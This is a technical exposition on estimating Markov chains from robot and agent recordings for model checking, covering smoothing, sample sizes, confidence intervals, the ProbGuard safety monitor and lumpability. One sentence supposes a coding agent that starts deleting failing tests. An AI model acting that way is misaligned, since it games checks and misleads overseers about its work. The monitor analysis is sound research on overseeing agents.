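Dong and colleagues applied this method to a Turtlebot3 Waffle Pi. They trained its policy in a simulated maze using deep deterministic policy gradient, which produces deterministic policies. The policy received the laser readings and set the robot's forward and turning speeds. For the physical tests, they scattered fixed and moving objects around a laboratory.

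The disturbance was random noise on the sensor readings. Each noise level has its own chain, because noise changes the policy's actions and therefore how often the robot gets close to objects. The authors grouped the recorded states by distance band and checked the resulting chains with PRISM.

They defined five properties. In the definitions, a "critical situation" is one in which the distance falls in the nearest band that does not count as a crash and the mission is still in progress.

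- *Safety* is the probability of finishing the mission without a crash.
- *Robustness* is the probability of getting into the critical situation and still finishing safely, divided by the probability of getting into it at all.
- *Resilience* measures how little the robot strays from a route on which it never comes within three metres of an obstacle. Each band has a penalty, and the authors compare the expected total over a successful mission with the worst possible total.
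- *Detection* measures how soon the robot first gets into the critical situation, relative to the length of a safe mission. A higher score means sooner.
- *Recovery* measures how many steps the robot then needs to return to negligible risk.

For the warehouse robot, with Close as the critical situation, safety is 10/11 and robustness is 19/22, or about 86%.

PRISM treats the expected number of steps to an event as infinite if there is any chance that the event never happens. Some missions never become critical, and some crash before they finish, so the formulas for detection and resilience give finite values only if the averages are restricted to missions in which the event occurs. Dong and colleagues left recovery out of the experiments because neither PRISM nor Storm could compute the kind of average it requires.

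To see how many runs they needed, they increased the number gradually to 500. The four remaining properties were stable from about 300 runs, so they used 300 from then on. This suggests the sampling error was small, but an error caused by the choice of distance bands would be just as large with 500 runs as with 300.

They also followed the properties through the first 300 training episodes. The values swung widely at first, while training was changing the network drastically, and later settled. They conclude that standard training cannot improve dependability, and that improving it requires objectives designed for the purpose. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one training algorithm and one robot. Their reward depended on acceleration and distance to obstacles, so there was little reason to expect it to improve all of these properties.

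Dong and colleagues also found that the properties conflict, so training may have to trade one against another. The conflict follows partly from the definitions. A policy that keeps well away from obstacles enters the critical situation later, which lowers its detection score even though it is safer. It is debatable whether such a low score is a fault.

### Missions that can end at any step

Dong and colleagues used a second chain to track whether a mission was over. At each step, this chain ends the mission with probability 1/L, where L is the average length of the recorded missions. The model checker runs both chains side by side.

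This makes the length of a mission *geometrically distributed*:

P(length = n) = (1/L)(1 − 1/L)ⁿ⁻¹

The chain gives the correct average mission length, L, but its most likely length is a single step. If L is 100, almost 10% of the chain's missions end within ten steps and 13% last longer than 200. Real mission lengths vary less, because a robot cannot cross a maze in one step.

How much this matters depends on how common crashes are. If the chance of a crash is 0.001 at every step, missions of exactly 100 steps crash 9.5% of the time, and missions with geometrically distributed lengths averaging 100 steps crash 9.1% of the time. If the chance is 0.01, the figures are 63% and 50%. The geometric model gives the lower figure because many of its missions are short and have little chance to crash.

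The second chain also ends missions at the same rate whatever the robot is doing, so a robot jammed against a shelf is as likely to finish as one on a clear path. For the warehouse robot, which can finish only from Clear, two chains of this kind would give a crash probability of 7.9% instead of 9.1%. Making Done a state in the main table, as in the robot's grouped chain, removes this error. Realistic mission lengths would also require the state to include the robot's progress along its route.

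### Moves that never occurred in the recordings

A transition that never occurs in the recorded runs gets an estimated probability of zero, which can be badly wrong for rare events. Each time the warehouse robot enters Close, it has a 5% chance of crashing before it gets out. In 20 such episodes, there is a 36% chance of seeing no crash. The estimated chain would then have no path to Crash, and the model checker would compute a crash probability of 0.

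The usual remedy is *additive smoothing*, also called Laplace smoothing. It adds a constant β to every count before dividing:

p̂(i, j) = (nᵢⱼ + β) / (nᵢ + mβ)

where m is the number of possible next states. *On Learning Markov Chains* (2018) gives a reason for it: some standard measures of error become infinite when an estimate gives zero probability to something that can happen. There is also a Bayesian justification, which *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes. If the true row was itself drawn at random from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, then adding the matching constant gives the best predictions of the next state. But this distribution treats every successor as possible, and equally likely on average, before any data come in. With four successors, it amounts to expecting a robot in Clear to crash at the next step with probability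 1/4.

The log of eleven missions has 200 moves out of Clear: 170 to Clear, 20 to Close, 10 to Done and none to Crash. Adding 1 to each count gives 171, 21, 11 and 1, out of 204. With the Close row unchanged, the equations are

33c = 21k + 1

k = (19c + 1)/20

and their solution is c = 41/261, or 15.7%. Without smoothing, it was 9.1%.

The added probability of crashing directly from Clear is only 1/204, or about 0.5%. But in the smoothed chain the robot runs this risk almost 16 times per mission, once for each move out of Clear. Nearly half of the computed crash probability comes from a move that never occurred and that the robot cannot make. Smoothing that works well for predicting one step can therefore badly distort a result about whole missions. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* adds 1 in this way to the count of every possible successor, including success and failure.

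More data or a smaller constant would weaken the effect. With ten times as many moves in the same proportions, or with 0.1 in place of 1, the result is 9.9%. A better solution is to rule out impossible moves before smoothing. If the robot travels at most 20 centimetres per step and Clear means that the nearest obstacle is more than two metres away, the robot cannot go from Clear to hitting a stationary obstacle in one step. The engineer can therefore fix the probability of moving from Clear to Crash at 0 and add 1 only to the other three counts. These become 171, 21 and 11, out of a total of 203, and the crash probability becomes 21/241, or 8.7%.

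An argument that a move is impossible has to account for everything that moves. If a forklift can come round a corner fast enough to hit the robot within one step, a direct move from Clear to Crash is possible, and fixing its probability at 0 would hide a real danger. One such move in the recordings shows that it is possible, but its absence from a short log is only weak evidence that it is impossible.

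When a possible move hasn't occurred in the recorded runs, the choice of constant can strongly affect the estimate. Suppose the 28 recorded moves out of Close were 20 to Clear, 8 to Close and none to Crash, and the Clear row has its original values. Adding 1 to each of the three counts gives a crash probability of 8.3%, while adding 0.5 gives 4.5%. The first figure is near the true 9.1% only by luck. With no crashes in the log, the result depends almost entirely on the constant, so the engineer should state this when reporting the result or record more missions.

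## Working out how many runs the estimate needs

An estimated crash probability can be wrong for two reasons. *Sampling error* comes from having a limited number of runs, and it shrinks as more are added. *Model error* comes from a chain that doesn't fit the agent, and more runs don't reduce it. The warehouse robot's grouped chain, with its single Close state, has both. Its transition probabilities are rough guesses after eleven missions and almost exact after a million, but even then the chain gives a 3.2% probability of a crash within ten steps, when the true figure is 2.2%. The formulas for choosing the number of runs deal only with sampling error.

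### Counting crashes

The simplest estimate doesn't use a chain. Run the agent n times, count the crashes and divide by n. If p is the true crash probability and p̂ the estimate, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an error larger than e:

P(|p̂ − p| > e) ≤ 2 exp(−2ne²)

To keep this chance below d, the number of runs must satisfy

n ≥ ln(2/d) / (2e²)

With e = 0.01 and d = 0.05, the estimate needs 18,445 runs. After that many runs, one can be 95% confident that the estimate is within one percentage point of the true value.

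The formula doesn't depend on the size of the state space or on the Markov property. The runs only have to be independent, take place under the same conditions and last long enough to determine the outcome. An oil patch can affect several steps of one mission without violating these requirements, but if it stays on the floor for the next mission, the runs are no longer independent.

Precision costs more than confidence. Halving e quadruples the number of runs, while lowering d from 5% to 1% raises it only to 26,492. The formula also prepares for the worst case, a probability near one half. A sharper version takes the observed share of crashes into account:

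n ≥ (2/e²) ln(2/d) [1/4 − (|1/2 − p̂| − 2e/3)²]

For the robot, with an observed share of about 9.1%, this gives roughly 6,500 runs.

A margin of one percentage point is too wide to be useful if the robot crashes once in 10,000 missions. Suppose 1,000 test missions produce no crashes. The 95% upper bound on the crash probability p is the value at which a crash-free test would still happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a bound of about 0.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of crash-free missions gives approximately the same bound, so showing that the probability is below 1 in 10,000 at this confidence level takes about 30,000 missions without a crash.

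### Simulating a neural policy

Few people can run 18,445 missions with a real robot, but a simulator can run them overnight. *Statistical model checking* means simulating a model many times, checking each run against a formal property, and reporting the share of runs that satisfy it, with an error bound. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a version for trained agents, *deep statistical model checking*, in which the neural network supplies each action the simulated MDP needs.

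The network stays a black box, as in COOL-MC, but the program doesn't have to store every reachable state, so it could handle the 12 × 12 collision-avoidance grid on which COOL-MC failed. It still needs an executable model of the environment.

Its developers tried it on Racetrack, a game where a vehicle must reach a goal line on a grid without hitting a wall, and each attempt to accelerate or brake has a 20% chance of failing. With e = 0.01 and d = 0.05, they found that some networks were highly unsafe, although the usual measures of training performance had not shown this. The networks had been trained to maximize a discounted reward, not the probability of avoiding a crash.

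### How an error in one row affects the answer

With a chain, sampling error in the table's probabilities causes error in the model checker's result. Suppose the five-state table had 0.015 instead of 0.01 for the move from Clear to Close-stuck, with the difference taken from the probability of staying in Clear. The crash probability would be 0.0075/0.0575, or 13.0%, so an error of half a percentage point in the table would cause an error of four points in the result.

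To a first approximation, the error in the answer is

Σᵢ N(i) Σⱼ Δ(i, j) h(j)

where N(i) is the expected number of steps in state i per mission, Δ(i, j) is the error in the entry for i and j, and h(j) is the probability of ever crashing from j. The robot spends 18.2 steps in Clear, and being stuck instead of clear raises its crash probability from 1/11 to 6/11. The formula gives 18.2 × 0.005 × 5/11, or 4.1 points, close to the exact 3.9.

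The longer an agent stays in a state, the more an error in that state's transition probabilities matters. For example, suppose a robot waiting at a door stays put with probability 0.998 at each step, gets through with probability 0.001 and gets hit with probability 0.001. Its chance of eventually getting hit is 50%. If the probabilities of getting through and getting hit were estimated as 0.0015 and 0.0005, every estimate would be within 0.0005 of the true value, but the computed chance of eventually getting hit would be 25%.

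### Confidence intervals for the chain's answer

Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification with Confidence Intervals to Establish Quality of Service Properties*, developed a way to turn transition counts into an interval for the final result. Their tool, FACT, first has a model checker solve for the answer with the unknown transition probabilities left as variables. In the robot's case, let g and f be the probabilities of moving from Clear to Close-stuck and to Done, and let x and y be the probabilities of moving from Close-stuck to Crash and to Clear. The crash probability is then

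gx / (gx + f(x + y))

FACT next uses the counts to compute a range for every unknown entry. It then searches for the smallest and largest values the formula can take while each entry stays within its range and each row adds up to 1. The confidence levels of the rows multiply, so two rows at about 97.5% each give a 95% interval for the answer.

The paper's worked example is a web application that is supposed to answer at least 2% of requests from one of its caches, without using the web server or the file server. Of 5,884 recorded requests, 3,174 went to this cache, and the cache could answer 187 of them. The 95% interval was 1.95% to 4.61%, too wide to tell whether the requirement holds. FACT shifted confidence between the two rows, keeping the product at 95%, and after 85 attempts found a narrower interval of 2.08% to 4.49%.

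The published bounds in this example are much wider than they should be. They match a calculation that squares a value of about 2.24, which the paper's formula leaves unsquared. The formula as printed gives roughly 2.6% to 3.8%, which meets the requirement without any adjustment. Counting outcomes directly gives a slightly narrower range and doesn't depend on the Markov property. Since 187 of 5,884 requests had the desired outcome, an ordinary 95% interval for a proportion runs from 2.8% to 3.7%.

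Intervals are most useful where the log has few observations. *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (2021) uses them instead of single estimates because the observations may lack transitions that are possible but rare. In the previous section's log with 28 moves out of Close and no crashes among them, the 95% upper bound on the probability of moving from Close to a crash is about 10%. If the other two moves keep their recorded proportions and the Clear row is unchanged, the robot's crash probability could be anything from 0 to 21%. Smoothing would have produced a single number without showing this range.

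When *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) applied FACT to a system with very small probabilities, the intervals should have widened as the confidence level rose, but they didn't always. The authors suspect that the optimization software couldn't handle such small numbers. The formula for the answer can also become unmanageable when the chain has many states.

### Guarantees for one property and for all of them

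FACT starts from the runs already recorded. Deciding in advance when to stop recording requires a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − d, the answer from the estimated chain is within e of the true answer. Work published in 2020 proved two such guarantees, and *ProbGuard* relies on both.

The first covers a single property, the probability of failing before the system returns to its start. As with the robot's grouped chain, dividing counts gives a failure probability exactly equal to the share of recorded runs that failed, so the chain needs as many runs as plain counting. For e = 0.1 and d = 0.05, the simple formula gives 185 runs.

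The second guarantee covers every property of *computation tree logic* (CTL) at once. CTL can express statements such as "the agent never reaches an unsafe state" or "it stays in safe states until it finishes". The guarantee requires knowing which transitions are possible and applying smoothing to them. Each state also needs enough recorded exits to make its whole row of transition probabilities accurate. The number needed depends on the chain's *conditioning number* B, which limits how much an error in a row can grow in the final result.

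For a given target set, the outcome is still open in any state from which the chain may or may not reach the target. Let ℓ be the smallest number of steps within which the chain has some chance of leaving this group of states from every state in it. Dividing ℓ by the lowest of these chances gives a value for that target set, and B is the largest such value over all target sets.

For the target Crash, the outcome is undecided while the robot is in Clear, Close-passing or Close-stuck. Close-passing always leads back to Clear, so from there the robot needs at least two steps to finish or crash, and the probability that it does so in two steps is 0.05. This gives 2/0.05 = 40, and no other target gives a larger value.

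The required number of recorded moves out of each state grows with (1.1 × B)², where the extra 10% allows for the error that smoothing adds. For the robot, this factor is 1,936. With e = 0.1 and d = 0.05, the guarantee requires well over 100,000 recorded moves out of each state, compared with 185 missions for the single property.

The estimate needs this many runs largely because the bound covers the worst case. For the earlier mistake of 0.005 in the Clear row, the bound allows an error of 40 percentage points, but the actual error was 3.9. The full guarantee can be practical for chains that settle quickly. In tests on small artificial systems, it took about four to seven times as many recorded steps as the guarantee for one property. The exception was a model of failing and self-repairing components, where the state with all nine components broken was so rare that collecting enough exits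 from it took an enormous number of steps.

No estimator would entirely avoid this dependence on rare states. In *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains*, Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019) proved that the amount of data needed to learn a chain from one long recording necessarily depends on how often the chain visits its rarest state and on its spectral gap, which measures how quickly the influence of the starting state fades. Their result is about chains that run forever, not missions that end, but the difficulty is similar. For example, an hour of recorded motorway driving doesn't help much to estimate what happens at a junction.

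Even the full guarantee only compares the estimated chain with a true chain on the same states. If the agent's movement between those states isn't a Markov chain, there is no true chain for the estimate to approach.

### A monitor that needs more runs than it had

*ProbGuard* is a monitor that intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. It is a good test of these ideas because its paper reports both how many runs the guarantees require and how many the experiments used.

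An expert first supplies predicates drawn from a safety rule. For the rule that a household agent must not leave the kitchen for too long with the stove on, the predicates are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. The program then estimates the chain from recorded runs, applying smoothing to the possible moves. In the paper's example, 31 of the 184 moves from the state "stove off, agent in kitchen" led to "stove on", or 16.85%.

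Some traffic laws set a deadline, such as stopping within ten seconds of a yellow light. For these, the monitor combines the chain with a small automaton that counts down the remaining steps. PRISM computes the probability of staying safe from each state. For the household agent, the monitor can compute these probabilities in advance and look them up during the run, which takes less than 50 milliseconds with up to 32 states.

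The simulated driving tests used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules. The table gives the average warning time before a violation, in seconds, at three thresholds for the probability of staying safe. The last row gives the false alarm rate on separate runs in which nothing went wrong.

| Scenario and rule | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
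|---|---|---|---|
| 1: stop for yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| 2: stop for red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| 3: no collision | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| 4: stop for red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| 5: stop for red light | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| 6: no collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| 7: yield in traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarms | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The longest warning, almost 39 seconds, comes from a setting that also raises an alarm on every safe run. At the 0.3 threshold, the only usable one, the monitor gave more than six seconds' warning in four scenarios and less than one second in the other three. A warning of 0.01 seconds is no help when the monitor takes about 0.1 seconds to compute the risk. It raised no false alarms, which is encouraging, but the safe runs came from only six scenarios. If there was one run per scenario, the true false-alarm rate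 could be as high as 39%.

An earlier monitor, REDriver, warned later in most cases at its two laxer settings. But at its strictest setting, it warned sooner than the 0.3 threshold did in scenarios 3, 4 and 5. The paper gives no false-alarm rates for REDriver, so we can't tell which monitor better balances early warning against false alarms.

The household tests used an agent run by the language model GPT-4o-mini. Stopping an agent at random would also prevent some unsafe outcomes, because the agent would finish fewer tasks. The last column therefore shows how many tasks would end unsafely if random stopping lowered the completion rate to the same level.

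| Intervention | Unsafe | Completed | Unsafe with random stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | |
| Stop below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 33.5% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 28.1% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 13.9% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | |

The monitor beats random stopping at every threshold, so the chain carries information about risk. The best result is in the last row, where the monitor adds a warning to the agent's prompt instead of stopping it. It's unclear how much of that gain is due to the chain, because the same warning at random moments might also make the agent more careful, and the experiment didn't test this.

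The paper uses e = 0.1 and d = 0.05, and calculates that the driving models need 185 to 1,016 runs for the single property. For the stronger guarantee, the household chains have conditioning numbers of up to 481 and need between 530 and 100,000 runs. In the driving chains, the car has a probability above 99.9% of staying in the same state at each step, like the robot at the door, and the conditioning number is between 10⁷ and 10⁸. Even at the lower conditioning number, the runs needed would take more than ten million years of driving at ten steps a second.

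The experiments used 30 runs per scenario or task. With d = 0.05, the simple formula gives a margin of 25 percentage points either way. The paper says that the small number was deliberate and that the aim was to see whether the monitor gives useful warnings, not to certify the chains. It also says that the guarantees don't cover predicates that leave out relevant history.

Also, 185 runs wouldn't be enough for the monitor. The first guarantee applies to a run from its start, but the monitor uses the risk from the agent's current state. A warning matters most when the warehouse robot is stuck, which would happen only about 34 times in 185 missions. By the same formula, the estimated chance that a stuck episode ends in a crash would have a margin of 23 points.

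The experiments therefore support using the monitor as an alarm with a threshold tuned on safe and unsafe runs. An alarm can work well even if its probabilities are off, as long as dangerous situations score lower than safe ones. The results don't show that an agent with a computed 86% chance of staying safe stays safe 86% of the time. Checking that would require collecting many moments with a score near 86% and counting how often a violation followed.

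### When a chain is worth estimating

Anyone who wants only the overall crash probability should count crashes.

One can check the same recorded runs against every question, so having many questions is a weaker reason to build a chain than it may seem. To be 95% confident that all of 100 answers are within one percentage point, one replaces d with d/100 in the simple formula. This raises the number of runs from 18,445 to 41,470, little more than double. The method works for any question that the recorded runs are long enough to answer, whether or not the states have the Markov property.

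A chain can give estimates for situations that nobody has recorded. If a new mechanism raised the robot's chance of freeing itself from 0.1 to 0.3 per step and left the crash risk at 0.1, only the Close-stuck row would change, and the crash probability would fall from 9.1% to 4.8%. Estimating that probability by counting crashes would require new missions with the mechanism installed. A chain can also give a risk estimate at every step, as the monitor does, by pooling what happened after all visits to a state.

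An engineer can save the most runs when failures are rare. Suppose a more careful robot gets stuck in 1% of its missions, and 1% of those missions then end in a crash, so that it crashes once in 10,000 missions. Estimating that crash rate to within half its value would take about 150,000 complete missions. If the engineer can start a simulator in the stuck state, they can estimate the two 1% probabilities separately and multiply them, which gives the same precision with about 3,000 runs from the beginning and 3,000 from the stuck state. This works only if a robot placed in the stuck state is as likely to crash as one that got there by itself.

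## Finding what makes grouped states depend on the past

In the grouped chain counted from the warehouse recordings, a robot in Close crashes at the next step with probability 1/28, or 3.6%. A robot that has just come from Clear is stuck with probability 0.1, so its actual risk is 1%. A robot that was already in Close one step ago must be stuck, because a passing robot leaves after a single step, and its risk is 10%. The previous state therefore changes the crash risk by a factor of ten, even though the five detailed states have the Markov property.

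Merging the states of a Markov chain typically destroys the Markov property, as *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) notes. An exact condition on the original chain determines when the merged chain is still Markov.

### The condition on the rows

Write P(s, H) for the total probability of moving from state s to any of the states in group H. A grouping is *lumpable*, or strongly lumpable, if

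P(s, H) = P(s′, H)

for every group H and every two states s and s′ that belong to the same group. The single entries of the two rows may differ, as long as their totals over each group agree. The condition goes back to a 1960 monograph by Kemeny and Snell, whose definitions *State symmetries in matrices and vectors on finite state spaces* follows.

*Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) takes up one of Kemeny and Snell's examples, the weather in the Land of Oz. After rain, the next day is sunny with probability 1/4, rainy with 1/2 and snowy with 1/4. After snow, it is sunny with probability 1/4, rainy with 1/4 and snowy with 1/2. Rain and snow can be merged into "bad weather" because sun follows each with probability 1/4. Sun and rain can't be merged because snow follows sun with probability 1/2 but follows rain with probability 1/4.

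The proof that the condition suffices is short. Let q(G, H) be the value that P(s, H) has for all members s of G. Suppose an observer has seen the whole sequence of groups so far, ending in G. The observer doesn't know the detailed state, but it is each member s with some probability w(s), and these weights add up to 1. The detailed chain has the Markov property, so from s the next step leads to H with probability q(G, H), whatever came before. The probability of H given everything observed is therefore

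Σₛ w(s) q(G, H) = q(G, H)

The weights may depend on the history and the starting distribution, but they drop out of the calculation, so the grouped process is a Markov chain with the table q for every starting distribution.

The condition is also necessary for one table to fit every starting state. If P(s, H) and P(s′, H) differ, runs that start in s and runs that start in s′ have different probabilities of being in H after the first step.

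Close-passing and Close-stuck fail the lumpability test for every destination they can reach. For example, they move to Clear with probabilities 1 and 0.1. Merging Done and Crash into a single state "Over" would pass, since neither state ever leads anywhere else, but the merged chain could no longer give the probability of a crash. Lumpability makes a grouping correct, but not necessarily useful. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) points out that even putting all states into one group gives a Markov representation.

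### Groupings that work only from some starts

A grouping is *weakly lumpable* if the grouped process is a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution. Crane, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2024), in *Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups*, illustrate this with card shuffling. A dealer repeatedly takes the top card of a four-card deck and puts it back at a random position. The detailed state is the order of the whole deck, but an observer sees only the top card, so all orders with the same top card form one group. Two decks with the Queen on top but different second cards have different probabilities for the next top card, so strong lumpability fails.

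If the deck starts in a random order, however, the three unseen cards stay in random order given everything the observer has seen. Each of the four cards is then equally likely to be on top next, and memorizing the earlier top cards doesn't help predict which it will be. If the deck starts in the known order Queen, Jack, Ace, King, the first card to replace the Queen on top is always the Jack. Later, any of the other three cards can replace the Queen.

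Crane and colleagues also present a test, due to Gurvits and Ledoux, for whether the grouped process is a Markov chain with one fixed table from a given start. For each group, the test collects the weights that each possible history gives to the detailed states. The process passes exactly when all the sets of weights for the same group lead to the same probabilities for the next group. Although there are infinitely many histories, linear algebra reduces the check to at most N − 1 rounds for N detailed states.

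For the robot, the check fails quickly. The history Clear, Close puts a weight of 0.9 on passing and 0.1 on stuck, which gives a crash risk of 1%. The history Clear, Close, Close puts all the weight on stuck, which gives a crash risk of 10%. A different start doesn't help unless the mission has already ended at that start, because every other start can lead to Clear.

When missions end, the grouped process's transition probabilities can also depend on how runs start. In a chain that can get from every state to every other, every start that makes the grouped process a Markov chain gives the same table of transition probabilities. Crane and colleagues show that this can fail in other chains. In their example, states 1 and 2 form a group. State 1 leads to state 3 with probability 2/3 and to state 4 with probability 1/3, state 2 has these probabilities reversed, and the process never leaves 3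 or 4. A run spends one step in the group and never returns, so the grouped process is a Markov chain from any start. But the probability of moving from the group to state 4 ranges from 1/3 to 2/3, depending on how often runs begin in state 2. If state 4 were a crash, an engineer could find no dependence on the past in the recordings and still get the crash probability wrong for a different mix of starts.

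### Why a failed grouping has no single table

When the states in a group have different rows, counting averages the rows, as it did for Close. Each state's weight is its share of the group's recorded steps, which depends on where the missions start, how long the recordings last and what the policy does. The table gives the weight of Close-stuck and the resulting chance of moving from Close to Crash in four situations. The rows for Close-passing and Close-stuck are the same in all four.

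| Recordings | Share of Close steps spent stuck | Close to Crash |
|---|---|---|
| Complete missions from Clear | 36% | 3.6% |
| The same missions, cut after ten steps | 26% | 2.6% |
| A policy that gets stuck in one encounter in twenty instead of one in ten | 21% | 2.1% |
| Missions that start in Close-stuck | 87% | 8.7% |

The third policy differs from the original only in how it steers in Clear, but it changes the Close row. Updating only the Clear row therefore gives a wrong model of the new policy.

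Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the problem to five states. From state 1, action a leads to state 2a and action b leads to state 2b. State 2a leads to state 3, and 2b to state 4. Once 2a and 2b are merged, action a in the merged state leads to state 3 with probability 1 if the previous action was a, and 0 if it was b. A transition table can hold only one probability for this step, so Vereecken and colleagues define a set of abstract MDPs for a single grouping, one for each choice of weights.

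A fixed policy determines the weights. An agent that picks a in state 1 with probability 0.7 will reach state 3 in 70% of its runs, so the chain for this agent should have 0.7 in that entry. An agent that prefers b needs a different value there, even though the environment is the same.

How much history matters also varies. For the robot, the last two groups are enough to predict the next one. *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (2012) calls a grouping *k-lumpable* if the last k groups are enough. In Allen and colleagues' four-state example, no k is large enough. The agent can repeat one action inside the merged group indefinitely, and while it does, the only clue to its detailed state is where it was before the first repetition.

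### Groupings that keep the value or the best action

Reinforcement learning has its own theory of grouping states, called *state abstraction*, with a different aim. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, summarizes five types that the three had analyzed in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (2006). The first type keeps the probabilities and rewards of each step. The other four keep, respectively, only the value of each action under every policy, the value of each action under the best policy, the best action and its value, and the best action alone. Planning with any of the first four types still yields an optimal policy, but planning with the last may not.

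That is a good result for someone who wants a policy, but a model checker needs the probabilities. A value averages over everything that may follow, so two states can have the same value but different transition probabilities. In the robot's chain, Clear and Close-passing have the same probability of ever crashing, 1/11, so grouping by this value would merge them, even though the robot can finish its mission or get stuck directly from Clear but not from Close-passing.

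The type that keeps each step is called *bisimulation*. According to *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022), it groups states only if their rewards and their transitions between groups agree. This is lumpability for each action separately, which may not be enough for a trained agent. Suppose two spots in the warehouse have the same row for driving straight on and the same row for the detour. If the neural network receives the detailed state and outputs "straight on" at one spot but "detour" at the other, the rows of the induced chain differ. Allen and colleagues avoid this by considering only policies that act the same way throughout a group. They also mention a variant of bisimulation that compares states under one particular policy. It suits an agent that has finished training, but each change of policy requires a new comparison.

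### Nearly lumpable groupings

Rows are rarely exactly equal in practice, so it matters how much error a small difference causes. Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, bound this error by comparing two calculations for each group. The first applies one step of the grouped chain and then spreads the result over the detailed states with fixed weights. The second spreads first and then applies one step of the detailed chain. The group's *mismatch* is the sum of the absolute differences between the two results. After k steps, the total error in the probabilities of the detailed states is at most the initial error plus k times the largest mismatch.

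For the robot's merged Close state, with the weights from complete missions, the mismatch is 0.37. After six steps the bound exceeds 2, the largest difference that two probability distributions can have, so it no longer limits the error. A finer version multiplies each group's mismatch by the probability of being in that group. It limits the error in the probability of a crash within ten steps to 35 percentage points, while the actual error is one point. The bound is so loose partly because it covers every detailed state, although we only need the probability of Crash.

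Merging Clear with Close-passing instead causes almost no error. Whatever its history, a robot in the merged state has a 0.9% to 1% chance of getting stuck at the next step. The resulting chain gives a 2.16% probability of a crash within ten steps, compared with the true 2.17%. Both groupings fail Kemeny and Snell's condition, so failing it is a poor reason on its own to reject a model.

### What the recorded state leaves out

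Engineers rarely have the detailed chain, so they have to ask what the recorded state might be missing. It often leaves out velocity. Suppose a robot moves between far, middle and near distance bands, changes band at every step, and keeps its direction nine times in ten when it is in the middle. If it arrives in the middle equally often from both sides, the transition table estimated from counts gives it a 0.5 probability of moving to the near band next. In the recordings, it makes that move 90% of the time after "far, middle" and 10% of the time after "near, middle". Runs generated from the chain therefore reverse direction in the middle band about half the time, compared with 10% for the robot.

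With an *actuator delay*, the state leaves out a command that hasn't taken effect yet. If the brakes respond after two steps, two lines of the log can both read "one metre from the shelf, braking" while one robot is slowing down and the other has only just sent the command. A sign of this delay is that the robot's movement fits the action recorded two lines earlier better than the current one. A *sensor delay* makes the policy react to where an obstacle used to be, so its choice in a given state depends on earlier states, as if it had memory.

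A *hidden mode* is a condition that lasts for many steps without appearing in the record. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives examples from manufacturing, where two workpieces with the same quality grade may come from different lots of material or have different kinds of defect. The paper's analysis still assumes that the grades follow a Markov process. That is doubtful if the lot affects several stages, because an early poor grade then suggests a bad lot and therefore more problems later.

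The warehouse has a hidden mode if the recorder omits the time of day. As before, the robot moves from Clear to Close with probability 0.06 at night and 0.14 during the day, and half the missions take place in each period. After ten moves out of Clear without an encounter, it is probably night, and the chance of an encounter at the next move is about 8%. After three encounters in ten moves, that chance is about 13%. A hidden mode like this produces runs that stay consistently easy or consistently hard. Unlike the two Close states, it can't be determined from the last two groups, because every earlier move adds some evidence.

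Reducing a language-model agent's situation to a label discards an unusual amount of information. The agent's next step depends on the full text of the conversation, which may contain a user instruction, a failed command or a plan the agent wrote twenty steps ago. Emadi groups texts by meaning, so two wordings of "x equals 5" count as the same state. That seems harmless, but a label such as "tests failing" for a coding agent is much coarser. The agent may correct its code after the first failure and may start deleting the tests after the fourth. In the runs, the probabilities of leaving the label would then change with the number of times it has already occurred.

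### Dependence on the clock

A process's transition probabilities can change with time without depending on its past, but if the time is not recorded, past states can help predict the next one. An example in Crane and colleagues' paper is equivalent to a marker moving around a ring of positions. At odd-numbered steps, the marker stays or moves one place forward, with equal probability. At even-numbered steps, it stays or moves one place back. Anyone who knows the step number can ignore the earlier positions. If the recording starts at an unknown step, the direction of an earlier move reveals whether the marker can next move forward or back, so the positions no longer form a Markov chain.

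*Time limits* are the simplest case. If a simulator stopped the warehouse robot after 50 steps, about 8% of missions would end that way, all at the same step. A table with an extra state "Timeout" would spread these endings over the whole mission, at about 0.4% per step. If the limit exists only in the simulator, one can leave the timeouts out of the counts, as with other unfinished runs. If the real robot has to return at the end of a shift, the time remaining belongs in the state.

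*Wear and drift* change the transition probabilities over many missions. If the brakes deteriorate over a year and the chance of moving from Close-stuck to Crash rises from 0.05 to 0.15 per step, the crash probability per mission rises from 6.3% to 10.7%. A chain estimated from the whole year's log gives a figure in between, which is too low for next month. The probabilities barely change within a single mission, so the problem is easier to detect by comparing counts from the first and last months.

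An *agent still in training* has a new induced chain after every update. Counts pooled over training describe a mixture of policies, none of which will be deployed. In a failed grouping, an update also changes the weights of the detailed states, so a group's transition probabilities can shift even if the agent acts as before in that group. These changes should appear at the updates, so this cause is easy to check if the log records the policy version. If the agent also learns during a mission, its next action depends on what has happened to it so far, and the transition probabilities then depend on history as well as time.

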